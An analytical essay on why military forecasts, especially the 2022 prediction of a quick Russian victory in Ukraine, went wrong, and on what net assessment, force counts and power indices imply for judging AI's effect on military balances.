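# Why forecasts of recent wars failed, and what that means for judging AI's effect on military power

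## Military balances, war forecasts and how to judge them

Military forecasters try to estimate what opposing armed forces could do to each other and how a war between them would go. Governments make such forecasts all the time, mostly in peacetime, to decide what to buy, whom to protect and whether to arm a country under threat. Think tanks, journalists and academics publish forecasts too. Artificial intelligence has been part of the subject since at least 2014, when the Pentagon launched a strategy that looked to robotics and AI to make up for the greater numbers of Chinese and Russian forces (Paul Scharre, *Losing the War of the Future*, 2026). Some writers now go much further, predicting that a lead in AI would bring a decisive advantage, meaning superiority so large that the other side could not resist effectively or prevent its own defeat.

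No war has tested that prediction. But people have long made forecasts about other wars, many of which were wrong, and some of the reasons they failed may also apply to AI.

### Four predictions in one

A forecast that one country will conquer its neighbour usually combines four predictions: that a war will start, that the attacker has the stronger forces, that it will win the opening battles, and that the war will end on its terms. Each prediction needs different evidence. Whether a war starts depends on leaders' intentions, which troop movements can reveal. A force's strength before the fighting consists of its equipment, training and organisation. The opening battles depend a good deal on the plan and on surprise. How a long war ends depends partly on things that do not exist when it starts, such as the shells that will be made in its third year.

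US intelligence foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but most experts then got the opening battles badly wrong by expecting a quick Russian victory. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), by the historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, documents this failure. Success in the opening battles also doesn't guarantee success in the war. Many of the same experts expected Russia's army to overwhelm Ukraine's but doubted that Russia could achieve its aims in a lasting way, according to World Politics Review's *Predicting Military Performance Can't Be Perfect. But It Can Be Better*.

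O'Brien has since built a general argument on this gap. According to The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"*, a review of his later book, he argues that wars quickly use up the soldiers and equipment each side started with, so the result comes to depend on who can replace the losses and develop weapons that suit the war they are fighting. Every state that entered the First World War planned for a quick victory, and none of the plans worked.

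An outcome forecast predicts how a war will go, including who wins, how fast and with what losses, but not whether it will start. A capability estimate is narrower, since it describes what a force could do if its commanders used it competently. The two are easy to confuse. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, reported a discussion among Russia specialists in which one theme was that the initial Russian war plan ignored Russia's own doctrine, its exercises and even the principle of having a single commander. An analyst could therefore have described the Russian army fairly and still missed the result. That excuses only the capability estimate, because leaders often waste the forces they have and an outcome forecast should allow for it.

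### Strength against whom, where and for what

A military balance is a comparison of what two states' forces could do against each other in a stated conflict. Stating the conflict is the most important part, and *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) makes the classic case for it. Andrew Marshall was then at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and from 1973 he ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment under several presidents. He pointed out that when people called the American forces of 1966 more powerful than those of 1960, it was often unclear what they meant, because other countries' forces had grown as well. He described most published measures of military power as "mere tabulations" of men and weapons. They left out distance, bases and supply, which can decide a war between forces that look equal on paper.

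Marshall thought an attempt that started from supply was more interesting. Analysts drew lines on a map of Asia to show how far out the United States and China could each sustain a given number of units over the existing roads, railways and ports. Unlike a list of divisions, the map showed that the two were equal at a point well inside the continent, even in difficult country such as the northern borders of India, where many people had assumed that China would have the advantage.

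Marshall also doubted whether military power can be ranked at all. If A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, it does not follow that A is stronger than C. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) gives an example, for another purpose, in which Country Green has modern aircraft and precision munitions and its neighbour Orange has the better army and navy. Suppose that Green could defeat Orange from the air, and that Orange could overrun a third country, Grey, on the ground. Grey might still hold off Green if it has good air defences and Green has little besides its aircraft, so no single ranking can represent all three results.

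Whether a military is strong enough depends as much on its goal as on its opponent. The United States outmatched both North Vietnam and the Taliban in nearly every kind of weapon but did not achieve its goals against either. RAND analysts cite two other countries that scored well on overall indicators and then failed: the Soviet Union, which collapsed from within, and Iraq, whose forces proved ineffectual in war. One side can also win decisively when the forces look evenly matched. Marshall's example was Germany's 1940 victory over French and British forces that were at least as strong on paper. Skypek attributes that victory to new ways of using the forces. This is part of what analysts call force employment, or how well a military uses what it has through tactics, training, planning and coordination between its branches.

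Net assessment grew out of these complaints. It means analysing both sides together, including how they would interact, instead of taking an inventory of one side. Cohen, who worked in Marshall's office in the 1980s, defined it as "the appraisal of military balances". In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) writes that "net" works as it does in "net profit". A business subtracts its costs from its revenue, and the analyst sets one side's actions against the other's. Bracken gives a case from the 1950s in which nobody did this properly. RAND's analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that Soviet bombers had unreliable engines and that few could have reached the United States. A handful of intelligence officials knew, but secrecy kept them from telling the analysts.

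According to Skypek, a net assessment in practice covers long-term trends, each side's doctrine, the asymmetries between them, and scenarios, often in the form of war games. A team that has to play the opponent in a war game is less likely to fall into mirror imaging, the assumption that another state thinks, plans and fights as one's own would. These methods do not make the results reliable. Marshall warned that the calculations available in 1966 tended to assume equal skill on both sides, and he wanted some way to allow for "the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning", which is still hard to do.

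### When a forecast has failed

A forecaster who calls an event unlikely is not necessarily wrong if it happens. Suppose a general puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and loses. That one loss is not enough to tell whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, uses this example and gives the standard solution, which is to collect all the battles that generals rated at 70 percent and check whether they won about 70 percent of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur is called calibration. Well-calibrated forecasters are still often surprised, but only about as often as their stated probabilities imply.

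Friedman measured calibration among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgements. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true about 58 percent of the time. They were also especially prone to believe false statements. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision. Friedman also reviews studies of working analysts, which disagree. One found that a Canadian intelligence unit had been too cautious across about 1,500 forecasts. Another found that American estimates about nuclear proliferation began overconfident and improved with time. Security professionals' first instincts therefore seem to lean towards overconfidence, but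 their judgements are not always overconfident.

This kind of test is hard to apply to wars because they are rare, the people who predict them seldom state a probability, and governments classify the judgements that matter most. An analyst who wrote that an invader would "probably" win can later say that the word left room for doubt. Critics can still look for confident errors and repeated errors. Cohen and O'Brien emphasise confidence, and found the experts' certainty no less remarkable than their mistake. If twenty analysts read the same reports and reach the same wrong conclusion about one war, that is closer to one failure than to twenty. The same mistake in several unrelated wars is much better evidence of a faulty method.

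Hindsight makes forecasting look easier than it was. In October 1941 the American journalist John Gunther wrote that, "as everyone knows", Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Japan proved him wrong within months, but Gunther had interviewed leaders in six countries that summer, and the claim had been true for nearly a hundred years. Bracken, who tells the story, concludes that perceptions of power usually lag behind changes in it. A critic therefore has to ask what a forecaster could have known at the time. People can also overcorrect once they know the result. Two months into the war in Ukraine, War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) conceded that Russian forces had done much worse than most analysts expected, but cautioned against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian military power from that alone.

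People also tend to remember only the forecasts that failed. The Weekly Sift's review lists confident expectations that proved wrong, among them American victory in Vietnam, Soviet success in Afghanistan and a quick end to the 2026 war on Iran. It includes no war that went roughly as people expected, so it can't show how often forecasts fail. Bracken similarly complains that collections of famous bad predictions make forecasting seem hopeless, when a little thought gets many things right. It is better to count every case of a given kind, as the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow did. His count, which Peter Rutland cites in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), found that since 1945 the country that started the war has lost 80 percent of the time. Some of those governments may have known the odds were poor and fought anyway,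 but it is hard to believe that most did.

Forecasts of wars in the past few decades have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic, according to another World Politics Review article. A forecaster who simply bets against the stronger-looking side will therefore not do much better. The article also quotes Cohen, who says that serving officers and intelligence officials get wars wrong about as often as journalists.

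### How AI could change a balance

A military balance is AI-enabled when AI used in weapons, targeting, command, cyber operations or weapons research makes a material difference to it. AI could do this in six main ways, some already in use and others still hypothetical.

- Autonomous weapons can finish an attack without a human at the controls. In Ukraine, as Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe, an operator flies a drone while it is still outside the range of Russian jamming, then hands over to an image model that locks on to the target in the camera picture and steers the drone in.
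- In intelligence and targeting, software can sort through more material than analysts could read. The Israeli military reportedly used machine learning to process data and recommend targets in Gaza, Scharre writes.
- Command is a matter of deciding and re-deciding quickly. During the war on Iran, US warplanes often received new targets in mid-flight, and by Scharre's account the US military used AI to help build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons for a single attack.
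- Cyber operations depend on finding flaws in software. In spring 2026 Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found critical ones that had gone unrepaired for years. Smaller specialised models were able to find some of the same flaws, according to Grossman and Goldman.
- For logistics the example is hypothetical. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, point out that a rearrangement of supplies can look attractive and turn out badly only several decisions later. A side whose software plans further ahead could lead its opponent into that kind of trap.
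- Faster weapons research might matter most and is the hardest to judge. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and submarines that rely on being hard to find might have lost their protection before the last of the planned American ones had first gone to sea.

Counting only one side's AI along these routes would repeat the error Marshall complained of, since the opponent will have AI too. Burdette and colleagues (2026) avoid this error in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, by examining four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Better image recognition, for example, helps an army find tanks,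 but its opponent can respond with decoys, and the report recommends that the US military use AI for deception, among other purposes.

How well a military will absorb AI is also unknown. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect depends mainly on how militaries assimilate it and less on the technology itself. None of the officials and experts they interviewed was confident of predicting what would follow.

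Several causes of past forecasting errors could also distort estimates of AI's effect on military power. Analysts have relied on material measures such as the number of tanks, and they can count chips and drones in the same way. They have misread the will to fight, which is the readiness of soldiers, leaders and a population to go on despite losses, and it is not obvious that better software would correct this. They have also overlooked adaptation, the changes in tactics, equipment or organisation that each side makes during a war in response to the enemy, and have assumed that others fight as they would themselves. These failures suggest caution about any claim that a lead in AI would settle a war. But they come from wars in which weapons research moved at a human pace. If AI speeds up that research, a forecaster who has learned from these wars to distrust technical superiority could underestimate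 it.

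## The forecast of a quick Russian victory in 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the three months before that, think tanks, newspapers and officials had offered many estimates of how such a war would go, including several that Kyiv would fall within hours or days.

### What forecasters said before the invasion

*Moscow's Continuing Ukrainian Buildup*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) dated 17 November 2021, judged that an invading Russian force would probably outmatch Ukraine's regular forces and overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours". CSIS, a Washington think tank, later published Cohen and O'Brien's study of the failed forecasts, which quotes many more. In December an analyst told the New York Times that Russia could devastate Ukraine's military in the east within 30 to 40 minutes, and the Financial Times reported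 that Russia could overrun Ukraine's army in weeks. On 29 January 2022 The Economist suggested that Russian troops might drive to Kyiv as easily as the Americans had reached Baghdad in 2003. On 10 February NBC News quoted the view that the conflict could be "basically over in a day or so".

The best-known estimate came from General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer. He told members of Congress in closed briefings on 2 and 3 February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, according to congressional sources cited in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. He expected about 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers to die. A Washington Post story of 5 February, which Stars and Stripes (2022) carried, described US assessments that an invasion could bring down the Ukrainian government in two days and kill or wound up to 50,000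 civilians. A day later, BusinessLIVE's *Russian forces almost ready for Ukraine invasion, US warns* (2022) reported US officials' estimates of 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian military casualties and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian. The officials gave no range or probability for the fall of Kyiv, which they said "could" happen within a couple of days.

It is hard to know how firmly officials meant that word. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King recalled being told explicitly that Kyiv "would" fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The classified briefings may have been firmer than the press reports, or King may have remembered a "could" as a "would". Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, did not dispute the wording and answered that the intelligence agencies had done a great job of predicting what Russia would do.

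The 72-hour estimate may have come partly from the Russians themselves. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that in October 2021 intelligence officials judged that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. If Milley's number came from that judgment, what he told Congress partly reflected Moscow's own hopes. The public record doesn't show whether it did.

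In the Stars and Stripes story, a Western security official doubted, as many others did, that Russia could hold the territory it took, and expected strong resistance from both civilians and the military.

French military intelligence made nearly the opposite mistake. It was closer to the truth about the fighting than the Americans were, correctly expecting that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" for Russia, but it took this as a reason to doubt that Putin would try. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his inner circle also thought an invasion would be irrational, and one adviser believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Even an accurate forecast that a war will badly hurt the attacker is poor evidence that it won't attack, because its leader may expect a different result.

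### What happened around Kyiv

Russia achieved some surprise. Ukrainian planners had expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had gone on since 2014, and took the Russian build-up north of Kyiv for a diversion. But the Russians failed to destroy Ukraine's air force and air defences, so Ukrainian troops could move and fight back. Ukrainian light infantry ambushed Russian armoured columns on the roads. Gustafson and colleagues write that Russian commanders had prepared supplies for only about four days, and that some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

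After a few weeks of fighting, the Ukrainian army, using mostly upgraded Soviet-era equipment, forced the Russians to retreat from Kyiv. By early April the Russians had left the area around the capital, and Milley told Congress that the war could last "years", according to Fox News. The Russians did better in the south, where they took territory from defenders who seem to have been surprised.

Because forecasters expected a short war, they also underestimated losses. By August 2023 US officials privately put Russian deaths at 120,000, thirty times Milley's figure. Milley had presumably been counting deaths in a short war, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. But governments weighing an invasion, or the defence against one, want to know the likely losses over the whole war.

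### How Cohen and O'Brien studied the failure

Cohen and O'Brien gathered 181 unclassified pieces of research and commentary, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major outlets, to find out what experts had believed. They sorted them by what each author thought of the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and a war between them. They held three workshops to discuss the results with intelligence analysts, military historians, former officials and specialists from Nordic and Baltic countries.

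They found that experts on the Russian military agreed to a remarkable degree. Between 10 and 20 people dominated the discussion, and governments and intelligence agencies regularly asked them for briefings. Hardly anyone was studying Ukraine's side. Major think tanks had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's perspective, all in the weeks or months before the invasion.

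Cohen and O'Brien also identified five kinds of evidence on which analysts had based their judgements. The analysts combined these in different ways, seldom with a stated method, and applied them unevenly to Russia and Ukraine.

| Kind of evidence | Applied to Russia | Applied to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Analysts counted troops, tanks and aircraft, and assumed that around 200,000 soldiers would be enough | They noted that Ukraine had less of almost everything |
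| Qualitative | They accepted that training and equipment had improved, largely on Russia's word | They rated Ukrainian troops a class below, despite reforms |
| Doctrinal | They ranked Russia's official ideas about how to fight among the most creative in the world | They saw mainly an attempt to copy NATO |
| Experiential | They took the war in Syria and large exercises as proof of skill | They gave little weight to eight years of fighting in the Donbas |
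| Political and social | They rarely mentioned corruption, or described it as mostly solved | They treated corruption and a supposedly weak national identity as serious handicaps |

The double standard is clearest in how analysts treated experience. Russia had sent few ground troops to Syria, where Syrians did most of the fighting, and its large exercises were scripted. Ukraine's soldiers had spent years fighting Russian forces and their proxies where a larger war was likely. After a bloody defeat at Ilovaisk in 2014, Ukraine also reformed its command, built up a corps of sergeants and, by 2019, doubled its number of artillery battalions. If analysts had written down a rule beforehand, such as that recent combat against a comparable enemy counts for more than exercises, they would have had to apply it to both armies.

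Estimates of how AI affects the military balance could be inconsistent in the same way. A forecaster could accept one country's demonstrations of autonomous weapons as proof of ability while dismissing another country's experience with cruder drones in a real war.

Cohen and O'Brien think that the analysts used evidence to support a view of Russian power they already held. If so, their agreement added less credibility to the forecast than agreement between analysts who use different evidence normally would. This explanation seems plausible because the analysts applied the evidence unevenly, but the same pattern could appear if most of them had never looked closely at Ukraine.

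The study has weaknesses of its own. Its sources date from February 2015, years before anyone was forecasting this invasion, to the end of April 2022, two months into the war, when it was clear that Kyiv had held. Two London think tanks, Chatham House and the Royal United Services Institute, account for 48 of the 181 items. Cohen and O'Brien also chose and read the sources knowing how the invasion had gone. They note that there were outliers and quote the confident majority at length, but they don't report what share of the writers predicted a quick victory, so readers can't check how large that majority was.

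### Renz's defence of the specialists

Cohen and O'Brien first accused the experts in newspaper and magazine articles in the spring of 2022. Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, answered those articles in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), a year before the longer study came out. She argues that the forecast of a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among specialists. By specialists she means people who know Russia and its language and have a record of research on its armed forces, in most cases from before 2014. She excludes journalists and occasional commentators.

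Many of these specialists had warned against exaggerating Russian strength. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the American analyst Dmitry Gorenburg noted that the operation showed nothing about whether Russian ground, naval and air units could fight together against a capable enemy. Two years later the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll wrote that the West might have underestimated Russia before, but that overestimating it was now "the greater danger". In 2017 Keir Giles, a British specialist, described the Russian forces as no longer broken, but not invincible.

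Renz blames policy-makers and pundits for the inflated image of Russia's military. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?", which concluded that Russia was neither a threat nor a partner. Russia seized Crimea within weeks. Renz argues that officials who had paid little attention to the Russian military then overcorrected, and that a frightening picture of Russia also helped those who wanted more spending on conventional forces. More careful work had little influence because it didn't support the case for that spending.

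Renz has a stake in this, since her own 2018 book is among the cautious works. But the historian Hew Strachan concedes part of her case in his foreword to the report by her opponents, Cohen and O'Brien. He cites her book among others and grants that the literature urging caution was "not insignificant", though it made little impact.

Renz makes her boldest claim about the last months before the invasion, when several specialists described how a war might go. She writes that none of them confidently predicted victory in days or weeks. Giles thought Russia might not be capable of a full invasion. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, considered one unlikely until January because the costs to Russia would be too high. The CSIS paper of November 2021 is hard to reconcile with Renz's claim, since it predicted that Kyiv would fall within hours and its only hedge was the word "likely".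 Renz could reply that it was not written by specialists as she defines them, but then her claim depends a good deal on who counts as a specialist. Forecasters could also predict a quick win and still be cautious about what would follow. Another CSIS brief, *Russia's Losing Hand in Ukraine*, predicted that Ukrainian nationalism would be a formidable long-term problem for Moscow.

The two sides even cite the same article. Michael Kofman, a leading American specialist, wrote in War on the Rocks on 24 January 2022 that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, and Cohen and O'Brien use the line as an example of overconfidence. Renz cites the article for its caution, because Kofman also doubted that Russia could make lasting political gains and warned that it would be hard to predict how a war might end after the opening move. Both readings are fair, because Kofman overestimated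 what Russian forces could do but did not forecast that Russia would win the war. Much of the dispute is about whether to judge forecasters on their assessment of Russia's military capability or on their assessment of what Russia would gain from the war.

### How to decide between them

The two accounts imply different things about who was most confident, so it should be possible to test them. If Renz is right, specialists on the Russian military were more cautious in the winter of 2021–22 than generals, officials and pundits were. If Cohen and O'Brien are right, the specialists were at least as confident as everyone else, and the doubts came from outside their circle. Cohen and O'Brien mention one group of outside doubters, the retired officers who had helped train Ukraine's army.

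A fair test would start by choosing specialists based only on what they had published before the crisis. A researcher would then collect everything those specialists and a comparison group wrote or said from autumn 2021 to 23 February 2022 about a possible war. Readers who did not know the purpose of the study would record whether each text predicted the opening battles, the end of the war or neither, and how confidently. Neither Renz nor Cohen and O'Brien did this. Both sides chose quotations, and it is easy to find either confidence or caution in a large enough set of articles.

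Even a good count would not show who influenced whom. Establishing that would require the classified estimates and the records of who briefed the officials. Renz's account would look stronger if intelligence agencies had forecast a quick Ukrainian collapse before they consulted the specialists, while Cohen and O'Brien's would look stronger if the agencies had relied on briefings by the same 10 to 20 people.

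Judging by the public evidence, Cohen and O'Brien have the better case about the opening battles, because confident predictions of a quick victory are easy to find in the months before the invasion. Renz is more convincing about the preceding years, when specialists described many of Russia's weaknesses that later mattered. All three agree that the West knew too little about Ukraine's army. Renz adds that Russia specialists could hardly have filled that gap. That is fair, but they could have been less certain about a war in which they had studied only one side.

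### The excuses

Cohen and O'Brien test several excuses for the forecast. They take their categories of excuses from *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of how experts explain away failed predictions.

The unusually detailed American warnings are a weak excuse for the failed forecast. They allowed Ukraine to prepare, for example by dispersing its aircraft, so they might be called an outside shock that upset a sound prediction. But Cohen and O'Brien answer that Ukraine's military had long taken the threat seriously anyway, and that warnings can't explain how well it fought around Kyiv and later around Kharkiv. The warnings were also public by February, when the government that issued them was still saying that Kyiv could fall in days, so they can't count as a shock to that forecast.

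Others say the forecast was almost right, and their best example is Hostomel, an airport less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv. Russian airborne troops attacked it on the first day of the invasion. Ukrainian national guardsmen, later reinforced by regular units, held them off for a day. The Russians then took the airport, but by then it was damaged. Some analysts argue that without the delay, Russian columns might have dashed into Kyiv and toppled the government overnight.

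Cohen and O'Brien reply that a column driving into a large, hostile city full of armed civilians might have done no better than the Russians did in Mariupol, a southern port where the defenders turned the fighting into a siege. They add that Ukraine could also have been luckier, with more troops at Hostomel airport on the first morning. Their verdict that the analysts were "simply wrong" is still a little too strong, since nobody knows what an intact airport would have changed. An analyst who had given Kyiv a 60 percent chance of falling could reasonably cite the delay at Hostomel as a defence, but it is a bad defence for one who had been nearly certain, because a plan that one day's delay at one airport could ruin did not justify that confidence.

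A third kind of excuse is that war is unpredictable, so no forecast can be certain and unlikely things sometimes happen. This is true, but it only helps people who expressed that doubt beforehand. It supports Kofman's defense of his warning about how the war might end, but doesn't excuse analysts who, in Cohen and O'Brien's comparison, described the invasion like a construction project.

The most interesting excuse, according to Cohen and O'Brien, is that Russia's army would have succeeded if Putin had not interfered. On this view, the general staff would have taken the Ukrainians more seriously and attacked along three routes instead of five. Putin and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, expected little resistance and imposed a worse plan. Cohen and O'Brien doubt this explanation. They see no evidence that the general staff objected to attacking from so many directions, which Western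 analysts had counted as a Russian strength before the war. They also think Putin had little to do with the poor logistics and the exposed columns.

They may be too dismissive on that last point. Gustafson and colleagues find that Putin did steer the planning, and that Russian staffs tend to work out the details of a decision their commander has already made. If an army packs supplies for four days because its president expects no resistance, its logistics problem has a political cause. The interference was probably real and damaging, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because the problem was known before the war. The British specialist Mark Galeotti had written in 2016 that Russian intelligence officers felt compelled to sugarcoat their reports to please the president.

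The discussion that CNAS reported included a related explanation, that the plan ignored Russia's own doctrine, and this explanation also has some merit. Analysts had expected a heavy opening bombardment of airfields, command posts and power plants, but Russia held back some of its firepower to spare civilian infrastructure. However, a bad opening plan mainly explains the first weeks. Later in 2022, long after anyone in Moscow could have expected an easy war, Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back around Kharkiv and retook the city of Kherson. If ignoring doctrine had been the main problem, Russian forces should have recovered once they returned to it. They stabilised from the second year of the war, but by then they had also had time to learn, so the recovery doesn't show which cause mattered more.

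Tetlock used the phrase "I made the right mistake" for another excuse, that the forecast was wrong but the opposite error would have been worse. Renz reports an argument of this kind. Many people probably saw overestimating Russia as the safer choice, since underestimating an enemy risks catastrophe while overestimating it mostly wastes resources. That is reasonable for NATO members planning their own defence, but much less so for a country deciding whether to arm Ukraine, because it may not help if it thinks Ukraine is bound to lose.

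### Did the forecast cost Ukraine weapons?

Cohen and O'Brien claim that pessimism about Ukraine's chances "restricted military support" before the invasion and made governments slow to send advanced weapons afterwards, partly because they doubted that Ukrainians could use them in time. They show that some experts advised against military aid or doubted that it would change the outcome. In 2017 an analyst argued in the New York Times against sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles, partly on the grounds that Russia's superiority was well established. An article in Foreign Policy on 21 January 2022 called any help that Washington could send in the coming weeks "largely irrelevant" to the outcome. Another analyst told a British parliamentary committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight even with very capable weapons.

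It is harder to show that governments held back because of this advice. Renz considers the claim difficult to verify with hindsight, and governments had other reasons for caution. At Milley's briefings, lawmakers complained that the administration had been slow to send anti-aircraft and rocket systems. Officials answered that a large shipment could give Russia a reason to invade, according to Fox News. Some think tanks opposed arming Ukraine because they wanted to avoid a lasting breach with Moscow. A government with either of these worries might have sent the same weapons even if it had thought Ukraine would hold out.

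The intelligence warnings also helped Ukraine. In London they strengthened the case for sending light anti-tank missiles, which proved important, and Gustafson and colleagues see the same effect in Washington. By early February the United States had allocated $200 million in security aid, and Britain and the Baltic states were providing another $600 million. The net effect of the agencies' work is hard to guess, because they expected Ukraine to lose but also helped to arm it.

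Records of government meetings would help show how pessimism about Ukraine's chances affected the supply of weapons, particularly any records of why officials turned down a specific weapon. The pessimism may have affected the kind of weapons supplied more than the amount. The analyst who told the British committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight wanted to equip it for an unconventional one, and shoulder-fired missiles suit that purpose much better than aircraft or long-range air defences.

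## Counting forces: what numbers and weapons predict

Before the 2022 invasion, published counts gave Russia 900,000 active-duty troops and Ukraine 209,000. Russia also had 2 million reservists to Ukraine's 900,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. With more than four times as many active-duty troops and almost twelve times as many combat aircraft, Russia seemed almost certain to win.

But most of those Russian troops could not join an invasion. The total included sailors, nuclear missile crews and garrisons as far away as the Pacific coast. In late December 2021 the Financial Times put the Russian force on the border at 175,000, a figure Strachan cites in his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study. Ukraine's army had about 150,000 soldiers, so the ratio was less than 1.2 to one.

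The national totals describe paper strength, meaning everyone in uniform and every aircraft on the books. Available strength is what can reach a particular war in working order and with supplies. To estimate it, an analyst has to subtract the units needed elsewhere, the equipment that doesn't run and the soldiers who exist only in the records. False records were a problem in Russia's case, and the discussion that CNAS reported dwelt on corruption and "gun-decking", slang for falsifying reports. For a defender, the analyst may have to add people instead, because a country under attack can call up those who were not in uniform before. By May 2022 Zelensky put the number of Ukrainians under arms at 700,000.

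Strachan compares Russia's troops with the ground they had to cover. Russia had 175,000 soldiers for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, or 175 per kilometre, including support troops such as drivers and cooks. Before the war, two analysts had argued that Ukraine was too large for its own inferior force to defend. The country's size was a problem for both sides, but an invader has to occupy the territory as well as cross it.

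He traces the habit of starting with totals to *The Military Balance*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly inventory of the world's armed forces. He thinks the inventory is a reasonable place to begin because equipment can be counted fairly exactly, but he objects that analysts then give the exact part of the estimate more weight than the rest.

### The three-to-one rule

Many analysts also relied on an old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. People usually cite it to argue that an attack will fail, but in 2022 it seemed to favour the invader, because national totals suggested that Russia had more than three times Ukraine's strength. Strachan calls the rule "profoundly misleading", since commanders have very rarely had such a margin.

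The three-to-one rule makes more sense when applied to a single sector of the front. In the late 1980s, when American scholars were arguing about whether the Soviet Union could overrun NATO, the political scientist John Mearsheimer defended it as a rule of thumb for the sector where an attacker tries to break through prepared defences. An attacker can reach that ratio there without a great overall advantage by leaving its other sectors thin. Mearsheimer's main opponent, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, replied that attackers had often won with much less. So even for a single sector, the rule describes a common difficulty for attackers but can't serve as a threshold for success.

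Strachan writes that Russia neither achieved nor sought a local advantage of three to one. But *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a later Royal United Services Institute report by Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, puts the Russian advantage north of Kyiv, the most important area, at about 12 to one. Ukraine had most of its regular brigades elsewhere. If that figure is right, Russia had four times the required ratio there and lost anyway. Forests and marshes kept its columns on a few roads, where most of the soldiers could not fight at the same time.

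A shortage of troops probably explains why Russia could not occupy the whole country, but it doesn't explain the defeat outside Kyiv. Using the wrong count is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the forecasts failed.

### How well power indices pick winners

One war can't show whether counting works in general, so political scientists have tested measures of power on many conflicts. The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Researchers compare two states using the capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both scores.

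Kenkel and Carroll, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), found that the ratio of two states' capabilities is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end. The standard data on these disputes go back to 1816 and include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Most disputes end in stalemate, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the two states could do fairly well by always using the usual frequencies of victory, defeat and stalemate as probabilities. Adding the capability ratio improves that forecast very little.

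Kenkel and Carroll then gave the underlying data to machine-learning algorithms and tested the predictions on disputes the algorithms had not seen. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. It improved on the ratio by combining the same counts more flexibly. For example, a learned model can give steel more weight in one century than in another, which a fixed average can't do. Material measures therefore contain information about who will win, but the usual way of adding them up loses most of it.

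The method can't yet be extended to AI. An algorithm can learn how much steel matters because states in past disputes had different amounts of it. Few if any past disputes were between states that differed greatly in AI, so an algorithm can't learn from them how much a lead in AI matters. Anyone who added computing power to the index as a seventh item would have to guess its weight.

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that the index makes poor, populous countries look strong by counting population and total output, although such countries need most of what they produce to feed and police their own people. In the nineteenth century, China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost to it repeatedly. Beckley therefore measures power by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head, so if two countries have equal GDP, the one with twice as many people gets half the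 score.

Beckley tested the measure on wars from the past two centuries. thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code* (2021) reconstructs the test from his published data. It turns the two sides' scores in each war into a fraction between 0 and 1, then uses a regression to see how well that fraction predicts whether the side that started the war won. Beckley ran the same comparison for GDP alone and for the composite index, and reported that his measure did better than either.

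Beckley reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), when he held GDP per head constant, democracy and Western culture no longer helped to explain military power, and democracy even seemed to weaken countries. He argued that development brings technology, infrastructure and educated leaders, without which military spending buys little. He treated the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception.

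An index can outperform another index and still predict wars poorly. Stephen Biddle, the political scientist who wrote the best-known critique of counting, compared several material measures with the results of wars between 1900 and 1992. The side with more people, troops or output won roughly between half and two-thirds of the time, depending on the measure. A coin toss would have been right half the time. By Lebow's count, always betting against the country that started the war would have been right 80 percent of the time. An index has to do better than that to add much to a forecast of a modern invasion.

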